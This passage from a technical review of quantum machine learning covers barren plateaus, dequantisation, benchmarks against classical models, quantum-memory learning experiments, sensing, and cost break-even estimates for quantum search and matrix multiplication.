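| 20 | 1 million | 1 second | 400 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 18 minutes | 900 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years | 2,500 |

Even then, the noise is as large as the slope. Cutting the noise to a tenth takes 100 times as many measurements, and those measurements cover only one angle in one training step.

Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, attribute the problem to the size of the space in which the circuit works. The loss is the overlap between the input state and the final measurement traced back through the circuit. Both belong to a space of 4ⁿ dimensions for n qubits, or about 10³⁰ for 50. Two random directions in such a space are almost exactly perpendicular, so nearly every setting of the circuit's angles gives nearly the same loss. This flatness also hinders optimisers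 that don't use gradients.

Avoiding a barren plateau doesn't guarantee successful training, because the optimiser can still get stuck in a poor local minimum. A circuit with a barren plateau can sometimes still be trained another way. In an example from Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues (2024), *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models*, a support vector machine finds the solution and a programmer then sets the circuit's angles to match. But any method that starts from random angles and improves them in small steps needs slopes large enough to measure.

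### Does avoiding the plateau make the circuit classical?

Researchers have found many circuits that provably have no barren plateau. Cerezo and colleagues argue that the structure that prevents the plateau usually also lets a classical computer calculate the loss.

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 qubits and ten layers of gates, each gate acts on neighbouring qubits, and only one qubit is measured at the end. Only gates whose effects can reach that qubit change the result, and they involve at most 20 qubits. A laptop can ignore the other gates and simulate the rest by tracking about a million amplitudes. If the measurement instead combines all 1,000 qubits, every gate matters, but the barren plateau returns.

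Cerezo and colleagues examined 11 families of plateau-free circuits, including shallow circuits, circuits with symmetries and quantum convolutional networks. In every family, the part of the calculation that affects the loss stays within a space whose size grows only as a power of the number of qubits. The proof that a family has no plateau usually identifies this space. A classical computer can then simulate the circuit within it and ignore the rest.

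The classical computer may first need some measurements from a quantum one. If the input state comes from a physics experiment, or from a circuit that is hard to simulate, a quantum device has to prepare it and measure the few properties that matter. The classical computer can then do all the training. Cerezo and colleagues therefore claim only that nobody needs to run the trainable circuit on a quantum computer, not that quantum computers are useless here.

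In some cases this first phase supplies nearly all the information needed to predict a circuit's output. For a very deep circuit with a single trainable angle, three runs at different angles are enough to predict its output at every other angle, as in the last section's example. But those three runs may be impossible without a quantum computer.

Warm starts are a second exception. A "warm start" begins training near a good solution, where the loss can have steep slopes even if it is flat almost everywhere else. There is no general proof that a classical computer can simulate training from such a point. For 5 of the 11 families, the classical method is reliable only for most random settings of the angles, and training could lead to settings where it fails. Standard tests suggest that this doesn't happen with quantum convolutional networks. Cerezo and colleagues propose returning to the quantum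 device for fresh measurements as training proceeds, but they have not tested the idea.

The argument also doesn't rule out polynomial speedups, since some of the classical simulations are slow, and it doesn't cover models with other kinds of loss, such as quantum Boltzmann machines.

Gil-Fuster and colleagues replied with a proof that some variational circuits can be both trainable and impossible to dequantise, assuming that some quantum computations stay hard for classical computers even with training data. Their circuit has two disconnected parts. One calculates a label Q(x) that is hard for classical computers, and the other contains the trainable angles. The output is

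Q(x)·cos(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_L).

Training only has to make the angles add up to zero, which is easy. The circuit then returns the right label because its designers built the answer into it. Gil-Fuster and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, and write that all natural-looking models to date are either trainable or hard to dequantise, but not both.

This was still the situation in late 2026. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (November 2026) gives a new condition that rules out barren plateaus and notes that the condition doesn't by itself make a circuit easy to simulate. But all the plateau-free examples in the paper are easy to simulate, and it claims no quantum advantage. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a circuit can avoid the plateau and keep an advantage. The evidence that no circuit can do both is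 a long list of cases, not a theorem, so a useful exception could still turn up.

### Easy to train, hard to sample

The most substantial exception so far involves generative models, which produce new samples instead of labels. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) introduces quantum models that a classical computer can train efficiently but, under standard assumptions, can't run efficiently.

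A Google team's model takes a string of bits as input and returns another string at random. The more zeros the input contains, the harder the output is to sample on a classical computer. The training data include many easier inputs, and learning breaks into small local problems without barren plateaus or bad local minima. The trained model can then generate outputs for the hardest input, all zeros, which requires a quantum computer. The team tested this on a 68-qubit processor. In the largest tests, the quantum model scored well above current classical ones despite hardware noise. The team inferred the results of those tests from an earlier 67-qubit experiment.

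This separates training from use, as Cerezo and colleagues had also suggested. But the distributions in the experiment came from quantum circuits of the same type as the model. There is no evidence that text, images or other ordinary data follow such distributions.

### Replacing the circuit with waves

A classical computer can also match a variational circuit without simulating it. The circuit's output is a Fourier series, a sum of waves in the input. Loading a number x once gives a + b·cos x + c·sin x, and loading it L times allows waves up to cos(Lx) and sin(Lx). The loading gates determine which frequencies are available, and the trainable gates determine how much of each wave appears. In the review *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks*, Monbroussou, Periyasamy and colleagues (2026) point out that the trainable gates can't set these amounts independently, so a circuit can represent only some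 of the functions its frequencies would otherwise allow.

A classical computer can fit a sum of waves directly, but the sum may have too many waves for this. With 20 inputs, each loaded twice, there are up to 5²⁰ combinations of frequencies, or about 95 trillion. Random Fourier features, the simpler method behind the optimised random features described earlier, use a random sample of perhaps 10,000 combinations instead.

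Sweke, Recio-Armengol and colleagues (2025), in *Potential and limitations of random Fourier features for dequantizing quantum machine learning*, worked out when this matches a variational circuit on regression problems, where the task is to predict a number. In outline, the classical method needs:

- a distribution over frequencies that isn't spread too thinly;
- enough weight on the frequencies that the circuit's best solution uses;
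- a fast way to draw frequencies from that distribution.

If all 95 trillion combinations in the example were equally likely, a sample of 10,000 would have about a one in 10 billion chance of including any particular one. But the same sample could be enough if the solution depends mainly on a few thousand low frequencies and the distribution favours them. A circuit can therefore keep an advantage over this method only on problems where at least one of the conditions isn't met.

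When the conditions hold, the classical model is guaranteed to come close to the best solution that any setting of the circuit's angles could give, whether or not quantum training would find it. A barren plateau makes only the quantum model worse.

*Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Grasa, Jerbi and colleagues, September 2026) extended this approach to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Q-learning estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation, and the quantum version makes these estimates with a variational circuit. The classical replacement uses a kernel whose functions include everything the circuit can represent, and refits it repeatedly as the estimates improve.

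Rodriguez-Grasa and colleagues require conditions similar to those for regression. The kernel's eigenvalues must shrink quickly, so that a few patterns account for most of the kernel. Those patterns must fit the reward estimates that come up during learning, and the kernel must be quick to calculate. The classical method then finds a policy close to the best that quantum Q-learning could find, using polynomial time and polynomially many samples. But the proof assumes that situations and actions are drawn uniformly at random. A real program mainly encounters situations that its own choices lead to, a case the researchers leave open.

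### How training data help classical models

As with the one-angle circuit in the last section, training data can let a classical model predict outputs that it can't calculate. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* gives an example in which p input numbers become the amplitudes of a quantum state, and an arbitrary quantum circuit turns that state into an output. If a classical computer could always calculate this output efficiently from the circuit's description, BPP would equal BQP. But the output is only a quadratic function of the inputs, with p² unknown coefficients, so a classical model trained on N examples can predict it with an average error of at most a constant times √(p²/N). With 100 input numbers and a million examples, this bound is 0.1 times the constant.

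If p is exponentially large, that may be too many examples to collect, so the paper also offers a test for more realistic cases. The test compares the table of similarities from a quantum kernel with the table from a classical one and reduces the difference to a single number, g. If g is small, the classical model is guaranteed to predict about as well as the quantum one, whatever the labels are. If g is large, one can construct labels on which the quantum model predicts better, though the real labels may not be like that.

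Many published quantum models failed this test. They spread the data over such a large space that all the points were too far apart, as in the 50-qubit kernel example. The researchers then designed a kernel that projects the quantum states back to a simpler description, and chose labels to favour it. With those labels, it clearly beat common classical models in simulations of up to 30 qubits. This shows that quantum models can win on tasks designed for them, but not how often ordinary data resemble those tasks.

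### Tests on ordinary data

For years, published results suggested that quantum models often beat classical ones. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) looked at 55 papers on quantum machine learning that used the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it didn't.

They illustrated how selection alone could produce this picture, without anyone cheating. Suppose classical models have an average accuracy of 65% and quantum models 55%, with some spread around each. If 100 researchers each try 20 quantum designs and publish only the best, the published quantum average is 74%.

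The choice of test can also mislead. Many papers use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but shrink the images to fit on a few qubits. At 4 by 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training set. Some papers test only whether the model can tell 0 from 1, which a simple linear classifier does almost perfectly.

For their own benchmark, Bowles and colleagues picked 12 influential quantum models, partly at random to limit their bias. They tested these on 160 data sets from six kinds of yes-or-no classification task, in simulations of up to 18 qubits without hardware noise. They tuned each model's settings extensively and compared the results with those of standard classical methods, such as support vector machines and small neural networks, rather than the best available ones.

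In tests by Bowles and colleagues at Xanadu, classical models did better overall than quantum ones. Almost all the quantum models did particularly badly on the simplest task, where a straight boundary separates the two classes. In many cases, removing entanglement (the quantum links between qubits) maintained or improved accuracy, and circuits without entanglement are easy to simulate at any size. Xanadu builds quantum computers, so the researchers had no commercial reason to prefer these results.

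Two comparisons from 2026 found no evidence that quantum models beat classical ones. *Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data* (2026) reports 970 experiments on nine data sets. None of its 29 comparisons between quantum and classical models showed a statistically significant difference. On six of eight data sets, the quantum models improved faster as the training set grew, but they never caught up with the best classical model. Kernel values from an IBM quantum processor closely matched the simulated ones, so hardware noise doesn't explain the result. In August, *Benchmarking Quantum and Classical Machine Learning Models on Oncological Data* (2026) compared quantum models with automatically tuned classical networks on several kinds of cancer data and found no evidence of a quantum advantage.

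*Matched but Not Better* (November 2026) compared quantum and classical models on six clinical data sets, giving both the same inputs. Well-built quantum models came within 0.05 of the tuned classical ones on the accuracy score but never beat them. The quantum models fell further behind when their kernel values were estimated from a realistic number of measurements instead of calculated exactly.

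These tests are small, and the clinical study mostly used four qubits, so they can't show how a quantum model with hundreds of qubits would perform. But barren plateaus and vanishing similarities get worse in larger circuits, so there is little reason to expect size alone to help. Even Monbroussou and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum software company Terra Quantum, acknowledge that gains have not yet appeared at scale. They see more promise in periodic data, small data sets and data from quantum experiments.

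### Did a quantum circuit improve Llama?

In May 2026 a team led by the company Multiverse Computing announced that quantum circuits had improved Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) added 6,144 trainable parameters to the model and left its original weights unchanged.

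The addition, called an adapter, sits in one of the model's 32 layers. There, the model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The adapter splits the list into 1,024 groups of four and applies a separate trained rotation to each. A rotation in four dimensions has six parameters, so the 1,024 rotations have 6,144 in total. Two qubits can hold four numbers as amplitudes, so a quantum computer can perform each rotation with a small circuit. Measurement loses the signs of the results, so the method reuses the signs of the inputs.

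The team measured the effect using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words.

| Adapter in one layer | Added parameters | Perplexity | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.877 | – |
| Two-qubit rotations | 6,144 | 8.752 | 1.4% |
| Two-qubit rotations with simulated hardware noise | 6,144 | 8.759 | 1.3% |
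| Unrestricted classical matrix | 16.8 million | 8.585 | 3.3% |

The unrestricted classical matrix did better but used about 2,700 times as many parameters. The Llama experiment did not include an ordinary classical adapter of about 6,000 parameters, so it doesn't show that the quantum form uses parameters more efficiently. A second experiment, on a compressed version of the much smaller model SmolLM2, allows a closer comparison. With about 4 million added parameters, unrestricted classical matrices reached a perplexity of 32.47, and the rotations that suit quantum hardware reached 32.88.

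The gain on Llama was also narrow. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Adding 192 adapters throughout the model improved perplexity by 5.5% but lowered reasoning scores. The perplexity test used text from Wikipedia, which also supplied about a fifth of the adapter's training text, so part of the improvement may come from extra training on similar material.

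A classical computer did all the training and calculated all the perplexities in the table, because running the full test on quantum hardware would have cost too much. The 156-qubit IBM processor only ran the finished adapter on selected questions. One full sequence took about 4 hours and 24 minutes on that processor. For each token, the same rotations take 16,384 multiplications, which an ordinary processor does in well under a millisecond.

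Aizpurua and colleagues say their two-qubit circuits are easy to simulate and claim no computational advantage. Their case for quantum hardware rests on larger circuits. A 10-qubit circuit with 200 layers has about 2,000 adjustable angles, while a general rotation of that size takes about 524,000 parameters to write out. But such a circuit can produce only a small fraction of those rotations, and the team trained its larger adapters on a classical computer by writing out the rotations in full. Current hardware also can't run those adapters accurately. In a simulation with the IBM machine's error rates, going from two qubits to three raised SmolLM2's perplexity about 35-fold and made its output incoherent.

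## What is gained when the data are quantum states?

When the data are quantum states, a learner that stores several copies and measures them together can need exponentially fewer experiments than one that measures each copy separately. The proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions, and no classical algorithm can remove the advantage. This advantage helps people who study quantum systems or detect faint signals, but it doesn't speed up training AI models on text or images.

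### Why two copies are better than one

Suppose each run of an experiment produces a copy of the same n-qubit state. In a conventional experiment, the learner measures each copy as it arrives and records the result. It can choose each measurement based on earlier results and use unlimited classical computing power to analyse them. In a quantum-enhanced experiment, the learner keeps copies in a quantum memory and measures two or more of them jointly.

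*Learning from memories of quantum states* (Altman, 2022) gives a simple example. A device produces either the same randomly chosen pure state every time or complete noise, and the learner has to find out which. If the learner measures the copies one at a time, both cases give strings of bits that look random. The pure state favours some strings over others, but with 100 qubits there are about 10³⁰ possible strings, so the learner almost never sees the same one twice. Telling the two cases apart this way takes more than 2^(n/2) copies for n qubits, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 qubits.

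With two copies in memory, the learner can measure whether the pair's state stays the same (even) or changes sign (odd) when the copies are swapped. Two copies of a pure state are always even, while two copies of noise are even only about half the time. Noise therefore has about a one in 1,000 chance of producing ten even pairs in a row, however many qubits there are.

Joint measurement also avoids the limits of the uncertainty principle in some cases. Two properties of a qubit, X and Z, each take the value 1 or −1, and measuring one disturbs the other because changing the order of the measurements introduces a minus sign. With two copies of the qubit, the learner can instead measure the product of the two X values and the product of the two Z values. Changing the order now introduces two minus signs, which cancel, so a single "Bell measurement" gives both products. The average of the X product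 is the square of the average of X, and likewise for Z, so the learner finds the size of each average but not its sign. For n qubits, the same method works at once for all 4ⁿ patterns that assign X, Y, Z or "ignore" to each qubit.

Joint access to two copies of a quantum state isn't always enough. The review *Distributed Quantum Information Processing* (2025) describes a hierarchy of tasks in which joint access to one more copy reduces the required resources from exponential to constant.

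### The 2022 experiment

In *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2021), Huang, Broughton and colleagues proved an exponential saving for three kinds of task. *Science* published the paper in June 2022.

| Task | Experiments needed without quantum memory | With quantum memory |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the size of one property from an exponentially large set | At least about 2ⁿ | A constant number |
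| Learn a property of a noisy state's largest component | At least about 2^(n/2) | A constant number |
| Learn to predict the output states of a physical process | At least about 2ⁿ | Polynomial in n |

The experiment on the first task used Google's Sycamore processor with up to 40 qubits, 20 for the system and 20 for the memory. The team prepared a state with a hidden pattern of X, Y and Z, whose average was 0.95 or −0.95. After the learner had made all its measurements, the team revealed two patterns, and the learner had to pick the hidden one.

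A conventional learner has to choose its measurements before the hidden pattern is known. If it chooses X, Y or Z at random for each of 20 qubits, it matches a given pattern involving all 20 about once in 3.5 billion attempts. In an ideal Bell measurement, the hidden pattern's product is 1 about 95% of the time, compared with half the time for any other pattern. The real measurements were noisy, so the team interpreted them with a neural network that ran on a classical computer and had been trained on simulations of fewer than eight qubits.

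McClean and Huang (2022), in *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments*, reported that at 20 qubits the quantum method reached 70% accuracy with 10,000 times fewer measurements than a conventional method would need. The team could not measure this saving directly, because the conventional method failed to reach 70% within 5,000 experiments on systems of ten or more qubits. For those systems, they compared the quantum results with the proved minimum for any conventional method. The 2025 *Science* paper discussed below gives the saving as about 100,000 times.

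The second test was to recognise whether an unknown process has time-reversal symmetry, meaning that its basic rule is the same when time runs backwards. The average of Y is exactly zero for symmetric processes but can be exponentially close to zero for others, so separate measurements rarely reveal the difference. With data from joint measurements, a standard program separated the two kinds of process without labelled examples, but its results showed no visible separation with conventional data.

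These tests used up to 1,300 gates, but the team created the states inside the same processor that analysed them, rather than taking them from an unknown system outside the laboratory. McClean and Huang call the experiment "contrived". A real application needs a transducer to move a quantum state from the experiment into the quantum computer without destroying it. Dunjko (2022), in *Quantum learning unravels quantum system*, considers this reasonable for some small optical experiments with diamonds but difficult for the Large Hadron Collider.

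Many questions about quantum systems also don't need joint measurement. *Information-theoretic bounds on quantum advantage in machine learning* (2021) shows that a classical learner needs about as many experiments as a quantum learner if predictions of a fixed property only have to be accurate on average. The exponential gap appears when the predictions must be accurate in every case.

### Why doesn't dequantisation apply?

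One of the three theorems concerns quantum principal component analysis, which finds a state's largest component. The theorem is compatible with Tang's 2018 dequantisation of that task because the two results assume different access to the data. Tang's classical algorithm has sampling-and-query access, so it can look up any entry of the data. An experimenter who holds copies of an unknown state can't do that, and Huang and colleagues point out that working out the entries precisely enough would take exponentially many copies.

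*Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks* (Cotler, Huang and McClean, 2021) showed how much the lookups can help a classical algorithm. Suppose one list has a billion equal entries, and another is the same except that its first entry is negative. A classical computer with sampling-and-query access can tell them apart by looking up the first entry of each. But the two lists give almost identical states when encoded in the amplitudes of 30 qubits, and any quantum algorithm that receives only copies of these states needs on the order of a billion copies to tell them apart.

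The same can happen when the states are very different. If one random vector has only real entries and another has complex ones, looking up one entry in each almost certainly identifies the real one. A quantum computer that has only copies of the states needs at least about 2^(n/2) copies to tell them apart.

A quantum computer can run any classical algorithm, so the classical computer succeeds in these examples only because it has more information. Cotler and colleagues therefore propose giving the classical learner only what a quantum computer could efficiently extract from the copies, such as measurement results. Under that rule, the quantum computer regains its exponential advantage for principal components.

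The rule doesn't restore the speedups of the quantum algorithms that Tang and others matched with classical algorithms on ordinary data. Cotler and colleagues accept that it is fair to give the classical algorithm sampling-and-query access when a computer builds the states from stored numbers.

### Learning a process with 100 modes of light

The 2022 experiment was limited to 20 system qubits. Liu, Brunel and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform*, used light to study a much larger system. They applied random shifts to the amplitude and phase of up to 120 modes, which here are successive pulses of light. The shifts were correlated across modes, and the task was to learn their joint distribution.

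The uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can measure both parts of a shift on a single pulse. The resulting noise hides fine detail in the distribution, and the number of samples needed to recover that detail grows exponentially with the number of modes. The team therefore entangled each pulse with a partner that did not go through the process, then measured the two together. Perfect entanglement would remove the noise, but the entanglement they achieved reduced it by up to 68%, so the number of samples needed still grew exponentially, though far more slowly.

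For 100 modes, the entangled method needed about 10⁷ samples, which take roughly 17 minutes to collect at the experiment's rate. The baseline method sends in unentangled pulses in the vacuum state and measures both parts of each shift at once. Liu and colleagues ran the baseline only for small numbers of modes and extrapolated that 100 modes would require 7.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take more than 20 million years to collect. Comparing the two sample counts gives the widely reported reduction of 11.8 orders of magnitude.

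| Test | Samples with entanglement | Samples without it | Saving | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a 100-mode process | About 10⁷ | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 11.8 orders of magnitude | Extrapolation for one method |
| Detect a feature in a 120-mode process | 10⁵ | At least 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 9.2 orders of magnitude | Proved minimum for any method |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their first result is not a provable advantage. The experiment used over five orders of magnitude fewer samples than the proved minimum for learning processes of this size without entanglement, but that minimum applies to learners that can handle a wider family of processes than the team tested. The 120-mode test supports a claim of provable advantage. In that test, the learner had to say whether a process had a certain feature, and found out where to look only after the measurements. It was right 56% of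 the time, not much better than guessing, but a learner without entanglement that used 10⁵ samples would have an edge over guessing of less than one in 10 billion.

As in 2022, the researchers generated the process themselves.

### How much noise can the memory tolerate?

Altman noted in 2022 that it was unclear whether these methods would still work on larger systems with noisy hardware. *Noise threshold for learning with quantum memory* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, December 2026) partly answers this. Noise in the memory multiplies the X, Y and Z signals by factors between −1 and 1. If the squares of the three factors add up to 1 or less, no method that stores half of a fully entangled pair can have an exponential advantage. When noise affects all three signals equally, each must keep more than about 58% of its strength for such an advantage to be possible. Ordinary Bell measurements need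 about 63%. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the same limit applies to every other method.

An experiment on a superconducting processor tested the joint method with nine entangled pairs, adding noise that weakened two of the three signals. When those signals kept 88% of their strength, each extra pair multiplied the advantage over having no memory by about 1.4, and nine pairs gave a saving of about 20 times. When they kept 40%, each extra pair made the joint method worse relative to having no memory. A simple three-qubit error-correcting code turned a shrinking advantage into a growing one, but only when the noise was much stronger in some directions than others.

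### Does this speed up AI training?

After the preprint of the 2022 paper appeared, one reader argued online that it pointed to a way to train much larger AI systems faster, and could make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely. Others replied that the paper was about modelling physical quantum systems and had nothing to do with machine learning as AI companies practise it. One of them noted that the experiment has to return its result as a quantum state.

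The paper supports the second reading. Its theorems concern the number of experiments needed on an unknown quantum system, not the computing time needed to train a model. The conventional learner fails because its measurements contain too little information, which a faster computer can't fix. A company training a language model already has its text as classical data and can read every token exactly, as often as it likes. Converting the text into quantum states would add no information and would bring back the loading problem.

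The misunderstanding is easy to make because the paper uses "machine learning" to mean any method that learns from data. The Science News headline, *Quantum physics exponentially improves some types of machine learning*, is similarly broad, but the article explains that the advantage applies to understanding quantum systems.

### Sensing

The most direct use is in sensors, where a quantum device interacts with the outside world before anyone measures the device. Khan, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantum Computational Sensing* that combining sensors with quantum processing can give an advantage on much simpler hardware than a purely computational speedup requires.

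In August 2026, Kannan, Prabhu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, showed in *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit* that one extra qubit can be enough for an exponential advantage. They connected a controllable qubit to a microwave cavity and used it to detect fine ripples in the distribution of a classical signal. The device recognised the signal with 70% accuracy after about 100 measurements. Conventional sensors of equal energy, including those that use squeezed light, provably need at least about 10 million times as many. But a conventional sensor can match this performance if its energy rises by a polynomial factor, so the exponential advantage matters only where energy is limited.

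The group also simulated two applications. A three-qubit receiver for weak wireless signals needed about 10,000 times fewer measurements than a classical one. In a search for dark matter streams, the improvement over the leading quantum methods was quadratic.

### Chemistry and materials

Joint measurement could also help physicists study materials at very low temperatures. Altman describes quantum virtual cooling, which uses joint measurements on k copies of a system at temperature T to determine how it would behave at T/k. Researchers have demonstrated the idea with ultracold atoms.

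A quantum computer can also simulate molecules and materials to produce training data for AI models that run on ordinary computers. This differs from learning from quantum states because the model learns from ordinary numbers, such as the energy of a molecule in a given shape. Any advantage comes from calculating those numbers faster or more accurately than a classical computer could, which requires that some quantum systems be hard to simulate classically, as is believed.

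*The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) cites proofs that adding data from quantum computers to a training set can make a classical model more powerful than standard classical computation. All three authors work for Google. The Quantum Insider's *Scientists Propose Using Quantum Computers Could Generate Data to Train AI* reports that two researchers from IonQ and Microsoft, which both develop quantum computers, have proposed that the machines' most practical near-term role may be training AI to simulate chemistry.

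The case for combining quantum computing with classical machine learning is that quantum calculations are likely to stay slow, while a simulation of moving atoms can need millions to billions of energy calculations. Do, Yoshida and colleagues (2026), in *From sparse quantum-computing data to atomistic simulation with universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, report that a recent simulation that relied directly on quantum hardware covered only 500 time steps. They instead took a classical model that already predicted the energies of many materials and adjusted it with 26 energies from calculations that used a quantum computer.

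The results were mixed. For a chemical reaction inside a carbon nanotube, the model's error in the energy barrier fell from 15.4 to 4.8 kilocalories per mole, but its error in the energy of the product rose from 7.3 to 12.2. Predictions improved for water in a porous material and for carbon monoxide on a metal nanoparticle.

This shows that a few accurate energies can improve a model, but not that they have to come from a quantum computer. The quantum part of each calculation covered at most four electrons in four orbitals, which allow only 36 arrangements with equal numbers of electrons of each spin. A laptop can solve a problem of this size exactly. Classical methods then supplied much of the remaining accuracy.

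## How large must a problem be before a quantum computer pays?

For search and matrix multiplication, a problem must be far larger than any that AI developers work on today before a quantum computer is worth its cost. A quantum computer can solve some problems in fewer steps, but at current prices each step costs about 10 trillion times as much as a step on an AI chip. The saving in steps outweighs the higher cost per step only once the problem reaches the break-even size, the smallest size at which a quantum computer beats a classical one of equal cost after hardware overheads.

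### The break-even formula

*The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023) proposes a simple way to calculate how large a problem must be before a quantum computer pays. It compares a quantum computer with a classical one of the same price, not with the world's fastest supercomputer, because a buyer on a fixed budget cares how much computing the money buys. It describes the hardware with a single number, C, which is how many classical operations cost as much as one quantum operation.

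Suppose a problem of size n takes nᵃ steps on a quantum computer and nᵇ steps on a classical one. The costs are then C·nᵃ and nᵇ, and they are equal when n^(b−a) = C, so the break-even size is

n = C^(1/(b−a)).

If C is a million and the quantum algorithm saves a factor of n, the break-even size is a million. If it saves a factor of √n, the break-even size is a million squared, or a trillion. Halving the difference between the exponents always squares the break-even size.

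### Where does the factor of 10 trillion come from?

In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues applied this model to deep learning, with C at about 10¹³. They compared what one dollar buys in one second on each kind of machine.

IBM rents out a 27-qubit superconducting processor for $1.60 a second. Such processors perform about 2 million gates a second, and error correction slows them by a factor of about 100. That leaves 20,000 logical operations a second, or 12,500 per dollar. The processor can act on all 27 qubits at once, which raises that to about 340,000 operations per dollar.

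An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and rents for two to four dollars an hour. At three dollars an hour, one dollar buys 20 minutes, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Dividing the two totals gives 7 × 10¹², or about 10¹³.

The same figure also follows from multiplying three factors:

| Source of the slowdown | Factor |
|---|---|
| A quantum gate takes longer than a floating-point operation | 10³ |
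| Error correction adds extra steps | 10² |
| AI chips do far more work in parallel per dollar | 10⁸ |

The last factor is the largest. An H100 does about a million operations at a time. The quantum processor can work on only 27 qubits at a time and costs about 1,900 times as much to rent.

Choi and colleagues used C = 10⁶ as their main estimate. They compared the speed of a quantum gate with the clock speed of an ordinary processor, which gave a factor of about 10⁴, and multiplied that by 100 for error correction. When they compared prices instead, they got 10⁸. Most of the increase to 10¹³ comes from making the comparison with an AI chip rather than a server processor, because the AI chip does about 24,000 times as many operations per dollar. Developers train AI models on such chips, so 10¹³ is the relevant figure here.

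### Searching with Grover's algorithm

Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, takes about √n steps to search an unsorted list of n items, while a classical search takes about n. So a = ½ and b = 1, and the break-even size is C², or 10²⁶ items.

One possible use in AI is hyperparameter search, in which developers try different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep those that train the best model. The largest such search in deep learning that Gundlach and colleagues know of involved several hundred experiments. For a search of 400 experiments, a quantum computer would need about 20 training runs instead of 400. But it would have to perform each run itself, and a run that costs a dollar on AI chips would cost about 10 trillion dollars on the quantum computer.

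Quantum search also fails if the same setting gives different results on different runs. Training usually involves some randomness, so a developer would have to fix the random choices in advance. Without a QRAM, the developer would also have to use a small sample instead of the full data set.

Quantum search could also help a reinforcement learning program choose the best of many possible actions, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the program would need more than 10²⁰ actions to choose from for this to be worthwhile.

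Some search spaces are much larger than this. If each weight of a neural network can take only two values, a network with 87 weights has more than 10²⁶ possible settings. But searching them takes about 10¹³ quantum steps, or 16 years at 20,000 steps a second. With 100 weights, the search takes about 1,800 years. The language model DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights. At that size, quantum search takes fewer steps than trying every setting, but nobody could finish either, and gradient descent finds good weights without trying every setting.

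### Multiplying matrices

Most of the work in training and running a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each entry of the product of two N-by-N matrices is the inner product of a row of the first and a column of the second. There are N² entries and each takes N multiplications, so the usual method takes N³ steps.

A quantum computer can estimate an inner product with a swap test, a circuit that measures how much two quantum states overlap. Given a QRAM, the time for each estimate hardly depends on N, so estimating the full product of two N×N matrices takes about N²/ε steps for an error of ε. No algorithm that writes out the full product can take fewer than N² steps, because it has N² numbers to write.

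If we ignore the allowed error ε, the break-even size is N = 10¹³. Meta's Llama 3 405B uses matrices about 16,000 wide. For two square matrices of that width, the quantum computer takes about 270 million steps, or 3.7 hours at 20,000 steps a second. One H100 running at full speed takes about 2 milliseconds. Including an allowed error of 1% makes the quantum computer another 100 times slower and raises the break-even size to 10¹⁵.

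Quantum computers do better when the user needs only part of the answer. If the product has very few nonzero entries, one quantum algorithm takes about N^(5/3) steps. Compared with the standard N³ steps, that lowers the break-even size to about 6 billion, though a classical algorithm might also be able to exploit the zeros. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector could take N quantum steps instead of N² classical ones, if the matrix meets the conditions for HHL. But neural networks usually process vectors in batches, which makes the task matrix multiplication again.

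*Reducing the Complexity of Matrix Multiplication by Quantum Computing* (2026) proposes using quantum multiplication to pass signals through a neural network, and reports tests in simulation and on superconducting processors. This approach would avoid measuring every amplitude, so it could get around the N² limit on writing out the result. But a network also applies a nonlinear function between its layers, which Gundlach and colleagues list as an unsolved difficulty for networks that run entirely on quantum hardware.

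### What does the exponent of 9/4 change?

A classical computer can multiply two N×N matrices in fewer than N³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and showed how to multiply them using seven block products instead of eight. Repeating this within the blocks reduces the number of steps to about N^2.81. Over the next five decades, researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.371.

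On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. It had shown in October that exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 are achievable, and the new proof rules out anything lower. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that any exact method for N-by-N matrices needs at least N^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

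Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this, and writes that he never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. With an exponent of 2, the quantum algorithm, which takes N² steps, would have had essentially no advantage over the best possible classical method. The proof shows that it will always have an advantage of about N^(1/4) over exact classical methods.

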